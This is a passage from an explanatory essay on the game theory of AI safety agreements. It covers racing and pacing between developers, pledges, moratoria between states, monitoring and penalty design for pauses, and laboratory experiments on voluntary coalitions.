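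One reply is to design a punishment that the injured parties have no reason to cut short. Suppose a cheat has to do three units in the next period while the other two signatories do only one each, and then all three return to three units. The two injured developers receive $6.5 million each during the punishment, the same as cooperation pays them. The cheat receives $2.5 million. It gained $2 million by cheating and loses $4 million a period later, so the punishment deters it if δ is at least one half, the same threshold as before. It also accepts the punishment at that threshold, because refusing would gain it another $2 million and bring the same punishment again.

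This is harder in larger groups. Say five developers have agreed to do five units each, and one cheats. If the cheat is punished by doing five units while the other four do one each, those four receive $8.5 million each instead of $12.5 million, so they would rather forgive it. To make up their loss, the cheat would have to do nine units. It would lose $27.5 million in that period, and would accept this punishment only if δ were at least 0.8.

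Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, reaches a related conclusion for treaties. He requires an agreement to be rational for the group as well as for each member. In a simple prisoner's dilemma with many players, he proves that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation. Depending on the problem, the limit can be below three countries or at least 200.

Another reply is that starting again may not be easy. After a breach, each developer does one unit because it expects the others to do the same, whether or not anyone wants revenge. To restore cooperation, they would have to believe one another's promises just after one of them has broken its word. The objection therefore depends on cheap talk working very well when it is least likely to. The strength of this reply depends on the breach, since rivals may accept an excuse for a late safety report more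 readily than for a secret training run.

The parties can also try to preserve the threat of a renewed race. Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The shared discoveries would let the lagging country resume racing if the leader broke the deal. A promise of money might not be credible, because nothing would force the leader to keep paying. They find that when technological leadership is very valuable, such rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

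### Racing and pacing between two firms

Each period of the repeated quadratic game starts afresh, but a developer that cheats for a year in an AI race keeps the capabilities it has gained. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that keep such gains. They ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down to a safe pace without government intervention.

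Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed g, between zero and one, that neither firm can increase. The risk of disaster depends only on the more advanced firm's capability. There is no risk while that capability is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk stays the same or rises as the gap grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

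Until then, firm i earns profit at the rate

exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ),

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. Both firms therefore gain when they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing pattern, when both firms are at the threshold, they advance at the same rate as it does. If one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader chooses the best moment to wait for it. Both patterns depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the current threshold. The results depend on the "effective hazard", which is the constant risk that would reduce profits as much as the changing risk of a race does.

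| Effective hazard | Which pattern is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing two firms racing together with two firms pacing together. Racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth rate of each firm's profit. If the risk of losing everything is smaller than that, both firms prefer to race, so they would not benefit from a pact. The public might still want one, but the only harm from a disaster in the model is lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms which cared about wider losses would find pacing easier to sustain.

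The upper cutoff concerns a leader whose rival never slows down. As long as the rival is behind, the leader's own speed determines the risk. Dropping to the safe pace reduces the leader's profit growth by (1 − g)α, a larger loss than in the first comparison because the rival keeps advancing. If the hazard exceeds that loss, the leader prefers the safe pace for a while even though its lead will shrink, so universal racing is no longer an equilibrium.

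When the effective hazard lies between the cutoffs, firms can end up racing although both would prefer to pace. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1, the discount rate is 3 and the threshold moves at half the maximum speed, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. For two firms that start level on the threshold, pacing forever is worth 0.40 per unit of initial profit, and racing is worth 0.345. But a leader cannot end the race alone. If it paces until its rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, the leader gets 0.340, slightly less than it would get by racing from the start.

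Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms give up less by waiting. With α and β unchanged and a constant risk of 0.3 above the threshold, only racing is an equilibrium if the threshold moves at half the maximum speed. At 80% of the maximum, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and at 90% only pacing is. Higher risk and greater patience also favour pacing. But even where pacing is an equilibrium, the leader keeps racing if safety starts too far behind, because waiting would mean giving up so much growth while the danger continued.

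The pacing pattern is also a partial answer to the objection about renegotiation, because it doesn't rely on a threat to race forever. If one firm breaks ranks and gains a lead, its rival races to catch up out of self-interest, and both can then return to the safe pace. Fudenberg and Koh examine the grim trigger too, under which any departure starts a permanent race. They find that the grim trigger sustains pacing whenever both firms prefer pacing to racing, provided that the risk never exceeds the upper cutoff. But it is open to the objection, since both firms would want to call off the race.

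### Progress that rivals cannot see

Both patterns rely on the assumption that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. In practice, a developer can train and use a model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag L between building a capability and deploying it. Rivals see the capability only once the firm deploys it, and only then does it affect profits and risk.

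A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can now race for a period L before its rival responds, which gives it a lead of L(1 − g). If both firms then race at full speed, the rival cannot close the gap, so the cheating firm earns higher profits until a disaster happens. In the middle region, as long as the risk always stays below the upper cutoff, pacing can last only if L is no longer than some maximum.

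If the hazard is a constant 0.9 and the other figures are as before, the longest tolerable lag is about 0.61 units of time. A firm that cheated for that long would earn about 36% more than in an even race. At a hazard of 0.6, pacing is barely better than racing, and the longest tolerable lag falls to about 0.09. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, because the danger alone deters a race.

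Firms can therefore benefit from committing to reveal progress before deployment. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the company could shorten the lag, though somebody would have to pay for the monitoring and act on the findings.

### Where a pledge could matter

A pledge to pace has no use below the lower cutoff, where the firms would rather race. Above the upper cutoff, it adds little to the incentives they already have to pace. Between the two cutoffs, the firms could end up either racing or pacing, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A public pledge could give each firm a reason to expect the other to pace.

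How far a rival should believe the pledge depends on the lag. With a constant hazard of 0.9, a firm that promises to pace and then races gets the following:

| Lag before the rival finds out | Payoff from a false pledge | Payoff if both race openly | Payoff if both keep the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.345 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.345 | 0.40 |

The credibility of a pledge depends on how quickly a breach comes to light. With no lag, a firm that intends to race gains nothing by lying, so its rival has little reason to doubt the pledge. At a lag of 0.3, the firms are in the position of the stag hunters. Each would keep the pledge if it expected the other to, but a firm that meant to race would make the same pledge, so the pledge is suspect. At a lag of 1, a firm does better by cheating on a trusting rival than by cooperating, so the pledge is worthless.

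The outlook is worse if rivals cannot react at all. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that each choose once how much of their computing capacity to devote to capability research. Its illustrative scenario has three labs and a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed. Racing labs devote 50% of their capacity to this research, although the labs themselves would do best if they all devoted 0.06%. At that lower level, another month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, but a racing lab would accept the delay only for a reduction of 8.3 points. Each lab would therefore speed up again, and a voluntary pledge would not hold because a breach brings no response. These numbers depend heavily on the assumed scenario.

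A credible commitment differs from an unenforced promise because rivals know that the developer will go slower. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports a model in which competitors respond to such a commitment by slowing down too, which can leave everyone better off. In Gan's model, when one of three labs slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize for winning is more than three times the value that each surviving lab keeps whether or not it wins. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

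Fudenberg and Koh's model has no participation stage. Both firms are in the game from the start, and because there are only two, neither can free-ride on an agreement among others. With a third developer, two could pledge to pace while the third stayed out. If the outsider were at the frontier and kept racing, it would determine the level of danger, and the signatories would give up profit without making anyone safer. If the outsider were far behind, their restraint would still provide safety until it overtook them. A pledge between the leading developers may therefore be worth having even if others refuse to sign, but its value falls as the outsiders catch up.

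### A moratorium out of self-interest

Governments face a similar choice over whether to pause development of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all economically relevant work. Critics of a moratorium often argue that each state would do better to keep developing it, no matter what its rival did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that this depends on how bad a state thinks losing control of the technology would be.

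In the model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that stays safe is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A loss of control does harm C to both states, whichever one causes it. A winner that paused is completely safe, while a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control. Racing also makes a state more likely to beat a rival that pauses.

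The formulas in their appendix give two thresholds for C. Above the first, a state prefers to pause if its rival pauses, and above the second, it prefers to pause even if its rival races. The table gives their values for two equally capable states, with little uncertainty about how capability translates into victory (σ = 0.1 in their notation).

| Assumptions | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause even if the rival races |
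|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), 15% risk | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller advantage (W = 0.7), 15% risk | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all (W = 1), 5% risk | 2.9 | 5.2 |

In the first case, a mutual pause is stable if each state thinks losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Reducing the risk to 5% raises the first threshold but lowers the second, because in the model a state that takes less risk also gains less speed.

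Between the thresholds, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of "trust", and it resembles Fudenberg and Koh's middle region. Suppose C is 2 in the first case. A state gets 0.50 if both pause, 0.45 if it races while its rival pauses, 0.13 if both race, and −0.06 if it pauses while its rival races. This is another stag hunt. Pausing is the better choice for a state only if it is more than about 79% sure that its rival will pause. A state that intended to race would also want its rival to believe in a moratorium, because it gains if the rival pauses.

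A moratorium is harder to sustain between unequal states. Suppose one of them has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, and C is still 2. The leader now prefers to pause whatever its rival does, but the laggard prefers to race, because a pause would leave it almost certain to lose. A mutual pause becomes stable only if C is at least 3.6. A promise from the leader cannot help, since the laggard would race even if it believed the promise.

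By contrast, a model from the research institute RAND that includes both the benefits of moving first and the risks, among them loss of control and war between great powers, suggests that incentives will continue to favour faster development. The two conclusions are compatible, because Roussel and colleagues say only that a moratorium becomes rational once C is high enough, and they accept that competition still dominates.

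They also argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, and cite opinion polls, open letters by researchers, and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from AI. The declaration is weak evidence, because a government that intended to race could have signed it just as easily. The new government institutes for AI safety are somewhat better evidence, since they cost money, but a state can fund one and still race.

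## Monitoring and penalties that developers would still accept

A developer may keep a promise it would otherwise break if inspectors can catch it cheating and someone can penalise it. But developers can read a voluntary agreement's enforcement rules before signing, so rules strict enough to stop cheating may also deter them from joining.

### The conditions for joining and complying

Write S for a developer's payoff if it signs and keeps its promise, T if it signs and cheats, and O if it stays out. Inspectors catch a cheat with probability q, but they also wrongly accuse an honest signatory with probability r. In both cases the developer loses F, which could be a fine or the value of a licence. A signatory prefers to comply if

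S − rF ≥ T − qF, which means F ≥ (T − S)/(q − r).

A developer that intends to comply prefers to join if

S − rF ≥ O, which means F ≤ (S − O)/r.

The penalty must therefore be large enough to deter signatories from cheating but small enough that honest developers still join. The upper limit exists only because inspectors sometimes wrongly accuse honest developers, who would otherwise not care how large the penalty was.

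In the quadratic example with five developers, an agreement between two of them pays each signatory $5 million if each does the two units it promised. A signatory that secretly does only one unit gets $5.5 million, and without an agreement each gets $4.5 million. So cheating is worth $500,000 more than complying, which is worth $500,000 more than staying out. The table assumes that inspectors catch half of all cheats.

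| Chance of accusing an honest signatory | Smallest penalty that deters cheating ($ million) | Largest penalty an honest developer accepts ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | No limit |
| 5% | 1.1 | 10 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.7 |

Once inspectors wrongly accuse more than a quarter of honest signatories, no penalty works. In general, some penalty meets both conditions only if

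q/r ≥ (T − O)/(S − O).

The penalty F does not appear in this inequality, so raising it cannot make up for inaccurate inspections. Better detection and fewer false accusations both lower the minimum penalty, but only the latter raises the maximum.

A third developer would get $6.5 million whether or not it joined this pair, so any chance of a false accusation would keep it out.

These figures assume that the penalty money leaves the group. If the two signatories paid their fines to each other, an honest developer would on average receive as much as it paid, and the maximum would no longer apply to developers that care only about averages. But each signatory would then profit from accusing the other, and the value of a lost licence cannot be transferred this way.

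Monitoring costs affect only the decision to join, because honest and dishonest signatories pay the same amount. An auditor that charged each of the two signatories more than $500,000 would end their agreement, no matter how accurate its audits were. But the economists McEvoy and Stranlund find that when environmental treaties with costly enforcement do form, more countries join them than join treaties without it, especially if monitoring is inaccurate.

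An earlier example suggests how this can happen. When each developer could do one unit of work for $1.5 million, two developers signed. If each signatory must also pay $1 million for an audit, signing is worthwhile only if at least three developers sign, so three do. The total gain to the five developers, net of the audit fees, rises from $7 million to $7.5 million.

Before they sign, developers can also reduce their temptation to cheat. In a model of repeated climate agreements, Harstad finds that when monitoring is imperfect, early investment in green technology reduces the need for long and costly punishments and makes punishment less likely to start. Likewise, an AI developer that automated its safety tests in advance would save less by skipping them, so a smaller penalty would be enough to deter it.

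### Penalising only those who promised

A government could avoid the joining problem by penalising every developer that cuts corners on safety, whether or not it has signed an agreement. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) argue in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* that this can do harm when the risk is low. They propose penalising developers for cutting corners only if they had promised to be careful.

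The model is a race between two developers for a large prize. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money, or skips them and moves s times as fast. If the winner skipped precautions, it has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained.

Two careless developers share the prize just as two careful ones would, but they reach it s times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. If we ignore the small costs and earnings along the way, the pair does better by being careful when s(1 − p) < 1. But each developer also has an incentive to outrun a careful rival, so one that thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless will be careful only if 3s(1 − p) < 1. When carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, caution is better for the pair once the risk exceeds 33%, but developers choose it without intervention only above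 78%. Between those figures, they race even though both would gain from slowing down.

When the risk of disaster is below 33%, the two developers do better by taking it, and Han and colleagues describe sanctions that prevent this as over-regulation. That judgement depends on whose losses count. In the model, the careless winner loses its prize in a disaster and nobody else is harmed. If the calculation included harm to rivals or the public, caution would become the better choice at a lower risk.

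Han and colleagues model a population of 100 developers to find out which behaviour spreads. The developers meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more, but occasionally one tries something different. An agreement takes effect only if both members of a pair sign.

| Type of developer | Does it sign? | What it does in the race |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Careful if the rival signs, careless if not; sanctions a cheat |
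| Complier | Yes | The same as an enforcer, but never sanctions anyone |
| Cheat | Yes | Careless |
| Careful outsider | No | Careful |
| Open risk-taker | No | Careless |

A sanction slows the cheat down, and the enforcer loses some speed by imposing it. In another version, an outside institution imposes the sanctions instead of an enforcer, and the results are similar.

Open risk-takers dominate when the risk is low, and careful outsiders dominate when it is high. Enforcers dominate in the lower part of the range where developers race against their own interests. Voluntary commitments do better than sanctions on everyone at low risk if sanctions are severe but place little burden on the developers that impose them. Universal sanctions would then suppress risks that are worth taking, whereas voluntary commitments let a developer take them by declining to sign. Commitments also do better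 at intermediate risk if sanctions place a heavy burden on the developers that impose them. Universal peer sanctions then leave a good deal of careless behaviour. Enforcers reduce it because they are careful only with a rival that has signed, so an open risk-taker cannot exploit them. At high risk, both arrangements lead to mostly careful behaviour.

Han and colleagues also make a practical argument for commitments. Regulators seldom know how risky a new technology is until people use it widely, and by then it may be hard to control. A voluntary scheme doesn't require the regulator to know the risk, though developers must still learn about it. In the model, they learn by copying successful rivals over many races, but the race to build the most powerful AI systems may happen only once.

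The model also assumes that promises are binding, that a developer can see whether its partner has cheated, and that nobody faces a false accusation. It includes only two developers, so neither can free-ride on an agreement among others. Han and colleagues expect larger groups to behave in much the same way, but they leave commitments among several developers to future work.

### Rewards, and the freedom to walk away

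Rewarding compliance can deter cheating without discouraging developers from joining. Han (2021), in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, models players who first decide whether to join a costly commitment and then whether to honour it. In this model, given a large enough budget, rewarding players who comply promotes cooperation better than punishing those who don't.

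Suppose every signatory that passes inspection receives a bonus b. An honest signatory passes with probability 1 − r and a cheat with probability 1 − q, so complying is the better choice if b(q − r) ≥ T − S. A fine F of the same size would deter cheating equally well, but it would reduce an honest developer's expected payoff by rF, while the bonus would raise it by (1 − r)b.

When inspectors wrongly accused 30% of honest signatories, no fine could support the agreement between two developers. A bonus of $2.5 million could support it, at an expected cost of $3.5 million for the pair. The money has to come from outside the group, because signatories who paid for their own bonuses would in effect be leaving deposits, and losing a deposit is the same as being fined.

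Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, add the option of walking away after signing. Two players first decide whether to accept a commitment, and each loses a small amount if both accept. They then cooperate, defect or leave. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. If either player leaves, both get a fixed payoff between 0 and 1.

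The freedom to leave makes players slightly more willing to accept the commitment, but without rewards most of them leave and they hardly ever cooperate. Song and Han compare a strict rule, which rewards only committed players who cooperate, with a flexible one, which also rewards those who leave. The strict rule produces more cooperation because under the flexible one some players commit, leave and collect the reward. The flexible rule can still give players a higher total payoff when leaving is nearly as good as cooperating and the budget for rewards is small.

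In one case, cooperation takes over under the strict rule once the reward exceeds about 0.75. A player who calculated carefully would still defect at that reward, because defecting against a cooperator gains 1. The 0.75 threshold depends on players imitating one another imprecisely, so it is a poor guide to how large a reward a company would need. Leaving also ends the game for both players in the model, whereas an AI developer that leaves an agreement can keep racing. The model more closely resembles a subsidy for joint safety tests, which should go to companies that complete the tests, not to every company that signs up.

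Sasaki (2013), in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation*, finds a more favourable role for optional participation. Some penalties are large enough to preserve cooperation but too small to end established defection. With such penalties, a compulsory game can remain stuck in defection, while an optional one ends in cooperation. Song and Han explain that in optional games, players who leave usually do better than those stuck in mutual defection, and cooperators then replace the players who left. The penalties must still be large enough to sustain cooperation once the group reaches it.

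### What two states would pay to monitor a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) combines joining, monitoring and compliance in a model of two rival states that consider pausing AI development. One state is six months behind the other. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, they race. If it accepts, each state pays its share of the monitoring in advance and then decides whether to pause or to advance in secret.

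| What happens | Payoff before monitoring costs |
|---|---|
| Both states pause | 2.5 each |
| One advances in secret and the other does not respond | 3.2 to the state that advances, 0.6 to the other |
| Both race | 1.0 each |

Gan assumes the numbers in the model rather than estimating them from data. Survival is worth 1 to each state, and control of the technology is worth another 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both states pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing the technology lowers a state's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Two states that pause and expect to share control equally therefore get 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 each. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control.

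Let m be the average number of findings about a secret programme that monitoring would produce each month, and w the number of months in which the other state can still respond effectively. The chance that no finding arrives in time is e^(−mw). If one arrives in time, the other state restarts its own programme, because its payoff is 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting. Unlike the grim trigger, this punishment benefits the state that carries it out.

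A secret advance thus pays 3.2 if nobody discovers it in time and 1.0 if somebody does. Each state is willing to pause if

2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)), which means m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w ≈ 0.383/w.

At the start of the pause w is 12 months, so deterrence takes at least 0.032 findings a month.

The decision to join sets the upper bound. Monitoring costs each state 27m, and a state that refuses it gets 1.0 from the race. It accepts if

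2.5 − 27m ≥ 1.0, which means m ≤ 1.5/27 ≈ 0.056.

An agreement is possible at any level of monitoring between 0.032 and 0.056. Both states prefer the lowest level, which leaves each with about 1.64.

At 0.032 findings a month, monitoring would have a 32% chance of uncovering a secret programme within a year. That is enough to deter cheating, because a state gains 0.7 if it cheats successfully and loses 1.5 if its rival finds out in time. A state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the most either state would accept. Even at the highest rate they would accept, a secret programme would succeed about half the time.

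Gan also assumes that monitoring never produces a false finding. If an honest pause instead had a 10% chance of collapsing into a race because of a false finding, pausing would be worth 2.35 before monitoring costs. Deterrence would require at least 0.041 findings a month, and neither state would pay for more than 0.050, so the range of workable agreements would shrink from both ends.

### Why the pause becomes harder to monitor

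During the pause, neither state improves its AI systems, but both continue to acquire chips. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later has more computing power from its first day, so it takes less time to catch up with the leader even though the capability gap hasn't changed. The leader therefore has less time to respond, and deterrence requires more frequent findings.

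| Month of the pause | Time for the follower to catch up (months) | Findings a month needed for deterrence | Payoff to each state after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The lower and upper bounds meet when the follower needs 0.383/0.0556 ≈ 6.9 months to catch up, which happens at month 18.9. After that, monitoring can still deter cheating, but its burden on each state exceeds that state's benefit from the pause, so the agreement fails even though neither state has broken it.

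If monitoring cost half as much, the states would pay for up to 0.111 findings a month, and the agreement would work until month 31.8. A secret programme started after that could not catch up before the end of the pause, which Gan sets at 36 months. If monitoring cost twice as much, the states would pay for at most 0.028 findings a month. That is less than deterrence requires on the first day, so the agreement would never start.

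If the leader needed a month to restart its programme after a finding, the agreement would last only until month 14.8. If the follower committed to matching the leader's safety research, the agreement would extend to month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both states.

These dates depend heavily on the assumed payoffs. If the payoff from an unanswered advance were 3.5 instead of 3.2, the agreement would end at about month 10. Gan also replaces the assumed risks with those from the scenario behind the model, in which a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe. Racing is then so dangerous that the leader would not restart even after discovering a secret programme, so monitoring deters nobody at first. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a restart less dangerous, and an agreement is workable only between months 6.1 and 10.4. When Gan assumes a much safer technology, the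 states have so little to gain from pausing that the agreement fails almost immediately.

The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a serious loss. But in Gan's simulation, a leader that waited out the full pause would fall behind for a while and still reach the final level of capability first. A secret advance is worth 3.2 only if the follower can use its temporary lead to gain something lasting.

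### From two states to several companies

Companies would face the same two bounds, but with different numbers. In Gan's model, a state that refuses the agreement triggers a race and gets a payoff of 1.0. If a company refuses, its rivals may sign without it. If they paused while it continued, it would get 3.2, the same payoff as a state whose secret advance went unanswered, and it would then accept no amount of monitoring. A minimum participation clause could make its refusal lead to a race again, but only if the others would really abandon the pause.

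Rivals of similar strength also have less time to respond to each other. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterrence then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and the agreement cannot start unless monitoring becomes cheaper. If the two developers are equal, a secret advance puts the cheating developer ahead immediately, so the outcome depends on how large a decisive lead must be. The agreement can last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, but it cannot start if six months' worth is enough.

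An agreement between two companies in the same country is easier to enforce than one between rival states, because a government can send in inspectors and a court can collect fines. If a company caught running a secret programme faced a fine of 1 as well as a race, 0.021 findings a month would be enough to deter such programmes at the start of the pause, instead of 0.032. Employees can also report violations, which may make monitoring cheaper.

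On the other hand, a company may accept less monitoring than a state would. Of the 1.5 that each state gains from pausing instead of racing, 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from lower development costs. A company that expected others to bear most of the harm from a catastrophe would gain less from the pause. The assumption that computing capacity keeps growing is also less certain to hold for companies, because a developer that had stopped training larger models might buy fewer chips. An agreement to limit those purchases would give signatories more time to respond.

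### When the leader would join

In Gan's main example, the two states are equally likely to win a race even though one is ahead. A leader that expects to win has less reason to sign an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines the leader's decision whether to sign, in a study of AI chips with a built-in processor that can verify or restrict how people use them.

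They set the value of an equal agreement to 1 for each side. Winning the race without a catastrophe is worth U, and losing is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. If d is the chance of catastrophe in a race and P is the leader's chance of winning when there is none, the leader joins if

U(1 − d)P ≤ 1.

For an agreement already in force, Aarne and Petrie use the illustrative values U = 1.5 and d = 10%, where d is the chance of catastrophe. At these values, a leader joins if its chance of winning is no more than 74%. A leader with an 80% chance would not join, because racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, compared with 1 for joining. Aarne and Petrie suggest that even this leader might join under plausible assumptions, and it would if it thought the chance of catastrophe was at least 17%. If it thought that chance was above 33%, it would join even if it were sure of beating its rival.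 Aarne and Petrie give this last threshold as 1/U, which would be 67%, but their inequality gives 1 − 1/U.

They note that the laggard could offer concessions to bring in a reluctant leader. At the illustrative values, a leader with an 80% chance of winning needs only 0.08 more than an equal agreement gives it. The laggard expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 from a race, so it could give up as much as 0.73 and still prefer the agreement. A deal is possible even when the leader is certain to win, since the leader would then need an extra 0.35.

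The laggard would have less to offer if losing the race were better than a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie consider realistic. If a safe defeat were worth 0.5, the leader with an 80% chance would need an extra 0.17 and the laggard could give up at most 0.37.

The leader also has to believe that it will receive the concession. A laggard could pay more than half of the monitoring costs in advance or admit inspectors to more of its facilities. Either would be more convincing than a promise to share future profits. The most useful concession might be a lower limit on the laggard's computing power, since a secret programme would then take longer to catch up and the leader could accept less monitoring.

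Chips built to block prohibited training would prevent most violations rather than just reveal them. But a state that found a way around the restriction could advance while its rivals' chips still held them back, giving it a better chance of winning than it would have under an agreement that relied on inspections. Aarne and Petrie think this danger might discourage states from joining. With inspections, all states keep unrestricted chips and can respond to a violation, though the resulting race could be very fast.

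Either the leader or the laggard may be the reluctant party. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the laggard refused to pause because a pause left it almost certain to lose. Gan similarly finds that when the leader's expected share of control rises from 50% to 55%, the follower gains less from the agreement, which ends at month 10.8 instead of 18.9. Aarne and Petrie's agreement gives both sides the same payoff, so the leader gives up an advantage by signing. An agreement that preserves the leader's advantage may need to compensate the laggard.

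## Experiments in which joining is optional and promises are free

The models so far assume that each player correctly works out what is best for itself and cares about nothing else. Economists can test these assumptions by paying people to play the same kinds of games, and researchers have recently put language models in similar situations.

### A laboratory test of the two-stage game

Hong and Lim had subjects play Dixit and Olson's two-stage game in a laboratory. The outcome fell short of full efficiency, as Dixit and Olson had predicted, but the shortfall was smaller than they had predicted, particularly with more players.

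The theory predicts the worst outcomes for large groups, so it matters why they did better than expected. One reason may be that people make mistakes. In the testing-laboratory example, theory predicts that each of the twenty developers will join only 4% of the time, so a mistake is far more likely to add a signatory than to remove one. If each developer had a one-in-five chance of deciding by coin toss, and otherwise joined 4% of the time, each would join about 13% of the time.

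| Developers | Predicted chance that the laboratory opens | With coin tosses, if nobody expects them | With coin tosses, if everybody expects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 19% | 13% |
| 10 | 6% | 24% | 7% |
| 20 | 4% | 50% | 32% |

In the last column, developers that decide carefully free-ride on those that toss a coin. With five developers, the careful ones join slightly less often, which cancels out the effect of the coin tosses. With ten or twenty, the careful ones never join, but the coin tosses alone still produce more signatories than the theory predicts.

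People may also join because they want to help. *Yes, I'll Do it* reports an experiment on the volunteer's dilemma, in which one volunteer is enough to provide a benefit for the whole group. If volunteering costs a quarter of what the benefit is worth to each person, then in the mixed equilibrium each member of a group of three volunteers 50% of the time, and each member of a group of 100 only 1.4% of the time. The subjects played once, in groups of three to about 100. In most treatments they volunteered more often than predicted, and volunteering did not fall steadily as groups grew. A higher cost discouraged them only in the smallest groups, which suggests that subjects in larger groups were not weighing the cost against their chance of being pivotal. Hong and Lim's overall result could reflect mistakes, goodwill, or both.

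Hong and Lim also let subjects communicate before play and found little evidence that it helped them coordinate on the efficient outcome. Messages helped in Charness's stag hunt, where both players want to choose the same action. In the testing-laboratory example, however, each developer would rather let others pay. Even if all five made honest offers independently and with the same probability, the chance that exactly three offered would never exceed 35%. If four offered, each would have a reason to withdraw.

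McEvoy tested the prediction that players will compete to be the first to refuse. Subjects in the experiments decided in real time whether to opt out of a coalition, and their behaviour matched the predicted sequence better in some conditions than in others.

### Whether members tolerate free riders

Groups can also try to solve the problem by creating an institution that penalises members who don't contribute. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, studied whether people set one up voluntarily. In theory, self-interested players may do so even if the institution binds only some of them and the rest free-ride. In the experiment, subjects formed institutions, though not always, and these increased both cooperation and the group's total payoff.

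Resentment of free riders is a plausible obstacle. In the laboratory example, each of three signatories gains $0.67 million while each outsider gains $4 million. Suppose a signatory dislikes every dollar by which outsiders are ahead of it as much as losing w dollars of its own. It would rather have no laboratory than build it in a group of three if

3.33w > 0.67, which means w > 0.2.

In a group of four, the gap shrinks to $2.5 million and each signatory gains $1.5 million, so a signatory refuses only if w is above 0.6. If w is between the threshold for a group of three and 0.6, three signatories won't build, which makes a fourth pivotal. Above 0.6, no group smaller than five will build, so each of the five has a reason to join if the other four do. Resentment can therefore support a complete agreement by making the threat to abandon the project believable, which a minimum participation clause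 could not do by itself.

Laboratory coalitions form less often as the payoff gap between members and outsiders widens. In another experiment, average provision rose significantly when a coalition could form only if every subject joined. Nosenzo and Tufano (2017) found that voluntary participation also increased provision in a public goods game played once, but only because people could respond to free riders by not taking part. Letting cooperative people choose each other as partners seemed to play only a minor role.

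A rule that everyone must join is harder to satisfy in a larger group. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) increased group size from four to eight and twelve, and found that institutions almost never formed in the larger groups. If each person were independently 80% likely to join and the institution needed them all, it would form 41% of the time with four people, 17% with eight and 7% with twelve. If it needed only three members, it would be more likely to form in a larger group.

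That difference may help reconcile the result with Hong and Lim's. Their larger groups did better relative to a very low prediction, so they could still have done poorly in absolute terms. Extra players also help when a few contributors can provide the good, but they hurt when members insist that nobody stay out. An AI safety agreement could face either situation. Three developers might pay for a testing laboratory that five will use, but they may be less willing to slow their work if the other two don't slow theirs.

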